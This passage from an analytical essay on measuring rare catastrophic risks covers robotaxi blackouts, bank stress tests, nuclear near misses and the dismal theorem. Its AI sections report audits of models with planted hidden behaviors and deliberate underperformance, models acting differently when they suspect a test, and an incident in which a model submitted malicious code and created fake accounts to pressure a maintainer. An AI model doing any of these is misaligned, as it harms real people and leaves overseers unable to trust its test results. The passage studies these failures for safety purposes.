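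Suppose the power fails and 800 cars ask for help at the same moment. Even if the rest of the fleet needs no help, the last car waits more than 11 minutes. If every car asks again at four more dark signals, the operators need 57 minutes to clear all 4,000 requests. Answering the first 800 within a minute would take 800 operators, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. As with mortgage defaults, the average rate is little help in predicting what happens when the cases stop being independent.

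Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars sent requests at only one dark signal in ten, the first wave would be 80 requests, which 70 operators could clear in a little over a minute. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. The company told city supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say how many people it had added.

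These changes deal with power cuts, but the next surge had a different cause. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Later that month the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

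### People as the fallback

Even with enough people on duty, abstention relies on them to make the right decision. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks its designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. It also takes away the routine work that would have kept up their skills, so the more reliable the machine is, the less practice they have had when they need to take over.

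People also tend to miss what they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance.

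A majority vote among seven students made the misses more frequent. Voting helps if each voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently, but here most students made the same mistake. If three independent voters each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority has only a 35% chance. Asking for a second and third opinion can therefore make people more likely to miss a rare disaster.

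Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of a commercial labeling app. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labeled. The app mixed in other images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no judgments of nine users missed 28% of the cancerous cells. A neural network trained on those labels missed 24%, so it had learned the users' bias. Raising the cancerous share of the feedback images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

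The best result with the 20% feedback came from asking users for probabilities and correcting those probabilities statistically, first for each user and then for the group. This cut misses to about 9% and kept false alarms at about 3%. The group correction was essential, because correcting each user alone had made individual misses more common. Both corrections relied on images with known answers, 116 of them cancerous, and few kinds of disaster offer that many examples. The participants were students and app users, not specialists, although researchers have found the same bias in radiology and airport baggage screening.

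Human misses change Chow's rule considerably. If the person who takes over misses a share m of disasters and never raises a false alarm, the cost of abstaining in the first example rises from 0.2 to

0.2 + 1,000 × p × m

| Disasters the person misses | Abstain if p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 and 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.00021 and 0.016 |
| 51% | 0.0004 and 0.0016 |

Even if a person misses only one disaster in 20, the system should hand over far fewer cases than the simple rule suggests. When the probability of a disaster is 10%, for example, the system should raise the alarm itself because the person might overlook the danger.

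### When stopping is dangerous

Abstention works best where waiting does little harm and the people who take over have time to look at the case because they aren't suddenly getting many similar requests at once. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until the next day, and NASA could have postponed the Challenger launch until the weather was warmer. A doctor who gets an uncertain test result can often repeat the test.

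A car in traffic has no default that is always safe. Pulling over to the curb is usually better than stopping in a lane, but a car can't always reach the curb, and hundreds of parked cars can still obstruct an evacuation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, on which remote help depends, so robotaxis need to be able to clear the road without it.

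A disaster can thus take away the safe default, the time and the spare staff at once, even though each may have been available in every earlier case. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city.

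## Stress-testing: trying the system on chosen crises

The emergency exercises that San Francisco wants are a kind of stress test, which tries a system under a severe scenario chosen in advance. A stress tester assumes an earthquake has happened and works out whether the robotaxis would clear the road. Unlike forecasting, this doesn't require estimating the earthquake's probability, which makes it attractive where the record is too short to estimate it, but the result applies only to the chosen scenario.

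### Four ways to choose a crisis

Suppose a small bank has $60 million in loans and $40 million in long-term bonds. It owes depositors $92 million, so it has $8 million of capital, and larger losses would ruin it. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more. This bank's bonds lose about 7%, or $2.8 million, for each percentage point that rates rise, and gain as much for each point that rates fall. The bank's total loss, in millions of dollars, is

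60 × share of loans lost + 2.8 × rise in rates

The table shows four ways to test it.

| Test | Loans lost | Change in rates | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the last recession | 10% | −2 points | $0.4 million | Survives |
| Invented recession | 12% | None | $7.2 million | Survives |
| Reverse stress test | None | +2.9 points | $8.1 million | Fails |
| Automated search | 4.5% | +1.9 points | $8.0 million | Fails |

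A crisis replayed from history is certainly possible, because it has already happened. But the next crisis may be different, or the system may have changed. In a replay of this bank's last recession, gains on bonds would offset most of the losses on loans, because the central bank cut rates then. The trading strategy that lost so much in August 2007 would have passed a replay of 1998.

An invented scenario can be worse than anything on record. Here the testers assumed heavier loan losses and no help from falling rates. But they were still thinking about a recession, so they missed the bank's main weakness.

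A reverse stress test starts from ruin and looks for what could cause it. Setting the loss at $8 million and solving the formula shows that a 2.9-point rise in rates would be enough, even if every borrower paid on time. Loan losses of 13.3% would also be enough with no change in rates. Countless combinations of smaller rate rises and smaller loan losses would produce the same result, so someone has to judge which deserve attention.

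Automated search can help with that choice. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a program that looks for the most likely path to failure in a simulator. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find plausible failures. The paper applies the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, to find the most likely near misses in midair. A variant looks for cases in which one system fails and another doesn't, which helps in checking a new version against the old one.

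Suppose the small bank's unexpected loan losses have a standard deviation of 5%, rate changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The bank is then most likely to fail from a moderate amount of both, as in the last row of the table. That combination is about ten times as likely as failure from loan losses alone. This ranking depends on the assumed probabilities, but the bank would fail in that scenario even if they are wrong.

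### The record in banking

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banks against a recession deeper than forecasters expected. They estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. The scenario proved too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% that year rather than the assumed 8.9%, and too harsh on house prices, which fell much less than assumed. The banks raised most of the money privately, and none of the 19 collapsed. But the government was also guaranteeing bank debts and lending on a huge scale, so it is hard to know how much the test contributed to the recovery.

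European tests had a worse record. In July 2010, regulators tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks passed, yet the Irish state took control of it that December. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, well above the 5% pass mark. Three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg rescued it. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, but the test measured its capital, not whether lenders would keep lending to it.

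The American scenarios had a different gap. According to CU Times (2023), nearly all of those since the crisis (the exceptions were 2013 and 2015) combined a recession with falling inflation and sharply lower short-term rates. In 2022 inflation was high and the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly. If market rates rise from 1.5% to 4%, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about 20% of its value. If they fall to 0.75% instead, it gains about 7%. A bank full of such bonds would therefore have looked safer in a typical official recession than before the test.

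In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank sold some of its many long-term bonds at a loss, which set off a run by its depositors. The bank had never taken the official stress test. Fortune (2023) explains that its average assets reached $100 billion only at the end of 2021, too late for the 2022 test. Even that test would probably not have revealed the problem, since its severe scenario also missed the rise in rates. A reverse stress test or ordinary supervision might have revealed it. Fortune reports that the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors were slow to recognize the problems and reluctant to be hard on the bank's managers.

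### Publishing the test in advance

The Federal Reserve's annual test helps set how much capital large banks must hold, so the banks have a strong interest in how it works. In December 2024, industry groups sued for more openness and a greater say in the rules. The following October, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. It also proposed publishing the models' equations, variables and assumptions, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

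The final 2026 scenarios, which the Federal Reserve (2026) released in February, were much the same as the October drafts. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) lists a peak unemployment rate of 10%, a fall of about 30% in house prices and a fall of 39% in commercial property prices. Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul* reports that the biggest banks passed.

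On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to make the new approach permanent. The Federal Reserve will seek comment on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), and the Federal Reserve expects it to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level.

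Simple arithmetic also gives half if results vary independently from year to year. But averaging slows the response to real changes. If the test shows a bank's required buffer should rise from 3% to 5%, the average rises only to 4% in the first year.

The one dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Banking groups replied that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. The main question is whether banks that know the scenario will prepare for a crisis or only for the test.

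The small bank shows how the two can conflict. Suppose its managers learn that the official scenario will replay the last recession. They sell $10 million of loans and buy bonds, leaving the bank with $50 million of each. In the replay, the bank now makes $2 million instead of losing $0.4 million. But it is also more fragile, because a 2.3-point rise in rates would now ruin it, where before it would have taken 2.9.

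But if the models are public, outsiders might catch errors, which can distort the capital requirements of every large bank, or notice a missing scenario, such as rising rates. Publishing the models while keeping the exact scenarios secret would probably preserve most of this benefit and make the tests harder to game. Using several very different scenarios would also help. The new rules do this to a small extent, because banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year and the worse result will count.

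Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital. He reportedly wants supervisors to use it flexibly, to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions. A bank couldn't prepare for such a test by rearranging its balance sheet. The bank would also find it harder to know how much capital it needs.

### Red teams and planted flaws

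AI developers have few past crises to replay, so they depend heavily on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. As in a reverse stress test, the red team starts from a harmful outcome, such as instructions for making a poison, and searches for requests that produce it.

If the red team finds nothing, the model may be sound or the team may have missed the flaw. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss flaws by planting some on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in its scoring. In the other, auditors who could only send messages to the models and read their answers could not identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

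For their own experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in models, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two methods to train the models not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

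With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

Different tests also caught different flaws. One tool gave the agent summaries of how the models behaved in ready-made scenarios, many of which gave the models a chance to commit serious sabotage. The tool lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but its effect varied greatly between behaviors.

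| Planted behavior | Found by conversation alone | Found with the scenario summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information that might help users harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The summaries seem to have distracted the agents from flaws they would otherwise have found. Agents that read the summaries questioned the models about a third as often, and half of those agents pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

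A real audit could have a lower or higher success rate than these. The agent knew there was a flaw to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that a narrowly planted behavior may be easier to detect than one that develops on its own. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model and had a limited budget, so a stronger auditor would probably do better.

A newer method, which retrains a limited part of a model, has already done better on some of the same planted behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that it succeeded on all seven models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the behavior in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, so the result is weak evidence about flaws that rarely appear. Even for flaws like those seven, a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of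 up to 35%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

### What a pass is worth

Planted flaws make it possible to put a rough value on a clean audit. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a system has a serious flaw, and let c be the chance that the test would reveal it. If a sound system always passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after a pass as

p × (1 − c)/(1 − p × c)

The table assumes a 10% chance beforehand and uses the success rates from AuditBench, with two better tests for comparison.

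| Chance that the test reveals a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 22.2% (average on the hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 35.5% (conversation alone) | 6.7% |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Passing a weak test should therefore change people's minds very little. If a system passes a test that uses conversation alone, a developer who had put the chance of a hidden flaw at 10% should still put it at 6.7%.

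Repeating a test helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw, and each test independently has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the system passes five times, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.35%. But if the test always reveals half of all possible flaws and never reveals the other half, because its scenarios don't cover them, the first pass reduces the chance to 5.3% and more passes don't reduce it further.

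The bank tests before 2023 were closer to the second case. Passing a test based on a falling-rate recession ten years in a row gave almost no evidence that a bank could survive rising rates. In AuditBench, changing the kind of test helped far more than repeating the old one. The agent using conversation alone found one planted behavior, skepticism toward AI regulation, in only one of 16 runs on a certain model. With the best tool, it found the behavior in 15 of 16.

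A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because one failure proves that the system has a weakness. It doesn't prove that the weakness matters. Any bank will fail if the assumed losses are large enough, so testers still have to judge whether the scenario is plausible. That judgment brings back some of the uncertainty about probabilities that stress-testing was supposed to avoid, though a rough estimate is often enough to decide what to fix.

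### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, point out that safety and ability tests assume a model behaves similarly under test and in use. They mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's responses so often included suspicions that it was being tested.

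*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

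A model that considers the possibility may not believe it or behave differently because of it, but testers are left with much less evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If a tester ran such a model 1,000 times and saw no misconduct, the rule of three would put the overall misconduct rate below 0.3%. Only about 40 of those runs would be free of suspicion, and from those alone the tester could conclude only that the rate without suspicion is below about 7%.

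Even those 40 may not be free of test awareness. Heidari and colleagues compared six smaller models' written answers with their internal activations. All six had an internal signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The signal might partly reflect the style of the questions, but a model's silence is still poor evidence that it suspects nothing.

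There is also some evidence that suspicion changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. The tester ran the task with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
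| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 87% less than the older one in runs with the line, but only 40% less in runs without it. The tester calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task and an unusually blunt hint. Still, it shows how a real improvement and a reaction to being tested can together produce a misleadingly good result.

Anthropic has looked for such reactions inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

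A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it look either better or worse than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mention a test often behave more safely, but also research in which the effect differs from model to model. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that the effect depends on the purpose the model attributes to the test. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A method that suppresses most signs of suspicion may therefore leave the kind that matters for safety in place.

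Making a test more realistic might reduce suspicion, but it can also make failures more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

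Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes everything is simulated. That seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes that people are not real is dangerous whatever its intentions.

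Good behavior in such a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or awareness of being tested.

### When the scenario is wrong

Defenders of stress tests reply that the tests were never meant to predict the next crisis. A test can make a system safer by forcing its owners to build reserves, write plans and practice, all of which can help in a crisis that nobody imagined.

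Capital is the clearest example, because it absorbs a loss whatever the cause. If regulators made the small bank hold another $4 million against an imaginary recession, it could survive a 4.3-point rise in rates instead of 2.9. American banks entered the 2020 pandemic with much more capital than they had before 2008, and they kept lending even though the official scenarios described more ordinary recessions. But government aid kept many borrowers from defaulting, so the pandemic was not a clean test of the banks' capital.

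This reply holds only if the test leads to larger reserves. After the biggest American banks passed in 2026, they paid record sums to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If a bank takes a pass as permission to run down its capital, a badly chosen scenario can leave it less safe than it would have been without the test. Extra capital would also have only partly protected Dexia, whose immediate problem was finding lenders.

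Plans and practice can help in an even wider range of crises. A rehearsal of almost any citywide emergency, such as an earthquake or a flood, could have revealed that San Francisco's dispatchers would wait on hold for Waymo's hotline. The organizers would have needed to include enough simultaneous calls, but not to predict a fire at a substation.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to capital is protection that works however the model misbehaves. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests and has strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Those changes would limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including some that no one has seen. Training a model not to create fake accounts would address that failure but might do little to prevent others.

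## Near misses, safety margins and precaution

Many failures stop short of disaster because a later safeguard works or because of luck. These near misses are far more common than disasters, so engineers can use them to estimate the probability of an accident that has not yet happened.

### From partial failures to accidents

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear reactors. A reactor needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down, so each has two diesel generators in case the grid fails. Across the whole fleet, reactors lose grid power three times a year, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, a reactor somewhere will lose all power

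3 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0012 times a year

or about once in 830 years. Nobody could wait long enough to measure that rate directly, but ten years of records would include about 30 grid failures and thousands of generator tests.

Accident-precursor analysis applies the same reasoning to individual events. The analyst takes a partial failure that happened and calculates the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. In this example, a grid failure counts as 1/2,500 of an accident if both generators were available, and as 1/50 if one was under repair. Adding these fractions over all such events gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect.

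The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a program of this kind after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor if it had at least a 1 in 1 million chance of damaging the reactor core, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. One significant precursor was a relief valve sticking open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same function stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

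The NRC's list has 29 significant precursors from 1974 to 1979, not counting Three Mile Island itself. Their estimated probabilities add up to about 0.95, and one accident occurred. One accident is too few to confirm the estimates, but the list can also be used to compare periods. The 16 significant precursors since 1980 add up to only about 0.06. The comparison is rough because the NRC's methods have changed, but it is better evidence of improved safety at American reactors than the absence of another such accident.

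A few events dominate these totals. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 counts as 0.4 of an accident, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 as 0.3. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Near misses supply more data than accidents, but the estimate of total risk still depends heavily on the rarest near misses.

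The NRC also looks for faults that overlapped in time. Suppose a test shows that one of a reactor's two generators would not have worked at any time in the past 30 days, and the other was under repair for five of those days. During those five days, any grid failure would have led to an accident, compared with one in 50 on the other 25 days. The five days therefore carried ten times the risk of the other 25 combined.

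Road engineers study traffic conflicts, such as two cars passing through the same spot within a second or two of each other. Suppose a junction has 40 conflicts a week and one in 10,000 ends in a crash, which works out to about one crash every five years. If a new layout halves the conflicts, engineers can see the change within weeks, whereas the crash record might take decades to show it. Halving the conflicts halves the crashes only if the share of conflicts ending in a crash stays the same, and it may not if the new layout also makes traffic faster.

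Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, avoided that assumption. They measured the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it, then extrapolated to a gap of zero, which is a crash. Allowing for chance, their estimates agreed with the crash records at seven of 12 junctions. This is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but the estimates are not accurate enough to replace crash records.

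### When near misses mislead

Minor and major accidents can have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that the company had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for a sign that its processes were safe. The rate of slips and falls reveals little about the chance of an explosion, because they have different causes from process failures such as an overflowing tank.

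Precursor analysis partly avoids this mistake, because it counts only events that lie on a known path to the accident. But analysts can miss a path. The Browns Ferry fire, the worst precursor on the NRC's list, began when an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables. Most of the NRC's computer models of individual plants still don't include fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess that risk separately, often without a precise number.

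People can also take a near miss as proof of safety. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than those who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

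When a barrier holds in a near miss, that is evidence that it works, so people are sometimes right to feel somewhat safer. But the near miss is also evidence that the earlier barriers fail, and people tend to overlook this. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

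How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they judge later risks. PreventionWeb points out that a hurricane that weakens just before reaching a city can seem to show that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An analyst who reports that a reactor had a 1-in-50 chance of an accident makes it harder for people to see the event that way.

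### Reporting AI incidents

Precursor analysis of AI would require reports of partial failures, but the main laws mostly require reports of harm. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth, which is closer to a near miss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

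The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it also defines by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The early warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified under either law, because they hurt nobody.

American nuclear operators must report many faults that do no harm. In 2024 they filed 165 reports, according to Hunter. Initial screening eliminated 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. That gives pilots a reason to report errors nobody else noticed.

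The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and nonprofit groups, accepts near harms as well as harms. It can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how likely it is, because it relies largely on news reports and doesn't record how often people used each system or which safeguards were still working.

### Margins, barriers and limits

Engineers can also protect a system without estimating the probability of an accident. They can use a safety factor, which is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the largest load its designers expect. American rules generally require an airliner's structure to bear 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. The extra strength protects against unusual gusts, bad materials and errors in the calculations.

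The protection a safety factor provides still depends on the tail. Suppose a town builds a sea wall to the 100-year level and then doubles its height. On the scale used earlier for return levels, the annual chance of the sea topping the wall falls to about 1 in 10,000 if the shape parameter is 0, but only to about 1 in 640 if it is 0.3. The extra height reduces the risk in both cases, but the town can't know by how much.

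Engineers also add independent barriers, such as a second generator, but one cause may disable several at once. For the generators in the first example, the table compares full independence with a case in which 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables them all, such as contaminated fuel.

| Generators | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a shared cause |
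|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 730 |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | about 1 in 990 |

With the shared cause, a third generator adds almost no protection, and even a hundred generators would all fail together once in 1,000 times. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent would underestimate the risk of all three generators failing by a factor of more than 100.

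In one case on the NRC list, at Salem in New Jersey in 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor failed because the same mechanism jammed in each, and operators had to shut it down by hand. In another, at Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps. The plant had both electric and steam-driven pumps, but they drew water from the same tank. Using different designs therefore helps only if the designs don't share a supply, a location or a maintenance crew. A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another has a similar problem if both were trained on much the same data.

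Exposure limits reduce the size of a possible loss rather than its probability. International banking rules generally bar a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. One borrower's default then can't ruin a healthy bank, however likely that default is, though many defaults at once still could. Similarly, an AI agent with a $100 spending limit can't waste more than $100, even if its developers have badly misjudged it.

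### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Roughly, if the possible loss has no limit and people have to learn the size of the risk from a finite number of observations, the expected loss can be infinite.

Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let people value an extra unit of consumption at C^(−η). If η is 2, as Weitzman suggests, a unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with a hundredth. Weitzman's measure of the cost of uncertainty is the expected value of that extra unit. If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, it is finite (leaving out the discount for time):

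exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

In practice, nobody knows s. An analyst who estimates it from n observations, without strong prior knowledge, has to allow for it being larger than the estimate. Averaging over the possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, whose tail thins only as a power law. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as the logarithm of C falls, which is eventually faster than any power law thins. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes the expected value finite.

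In the table, consumption falls to e^(−y). The thin tail is proportional to exp(−y²/2) and the fat tail to y^(−10). The last two columns multiply each tail by the value of an extra unit of consumption.

| y | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Contribution, thin tail | Contribution, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/148 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 490 million | 10^(−13) | 0.05 |
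| 20 | 1/490 million | 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^(−70) | 23,000 |

The theorem's infinity thus comes from levels of consumption at which everyone would already be dead. Weitzman accepts this and sets a floor, below which civilization ends. He ties the floor to a number, here called λ, that measures how much people would pay to avoid that outcome. If λ is 100, they would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk. In general, for a risk with probability p and an η of 2, his model implies that they would give up a share

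λp/(1 + λp)

For a 1-in-200 risk, that is 33% of consumption if λ is 100 and 83% if it is 1,000. The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops the point with a simpler model, in which the chance that consumption falls below a share c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. The expected loss of welfare is then infinite only if η is at least a + 1, so either the tail has to be very fat (small a) or people have to be extremely averse to risk (large η).

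Nordhaus estimated a from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. With an a of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's behavior normally implies. His data are reasonable evidence about wars and depressions, but a country in collapse can trade with the rest of the world and get aid from it, which would be impossible in a global catastrophe. The lowest estimates also came from the worst collapses, so the tail may be fatter than the full sample suggests.

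Nordhaus also objects that the theorem leads to absurd choices. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. The theorem also doesn't include any policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes wouldn't affect which policy is best, even if they made up most of the expected loss.

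In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function, but the result depends heavily on how they do it. The figures of 33% and 83% support this. Nordhaus is right that the infinity requires strong assumptions, but a finite answer may be no more reliable, as Weitzman argues. Both agree that analysts should not ignore the tail.

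However, new evidence can considerably lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman averaged 22 studies and estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7 °C of warming, before accounting for further feedbacks. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combined several kinds of evidence and judged that the warming was very likely to be between 2 and 5 °C.

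### Choosing without probabilities

When nobody can agree on a probability, a planner can use a rule that doesn't need one. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a sea wall. The losses in the table include the cost of the wall.

| Choice | Loss without a flood | Loss with a flood | Worst loss | Largest regret |
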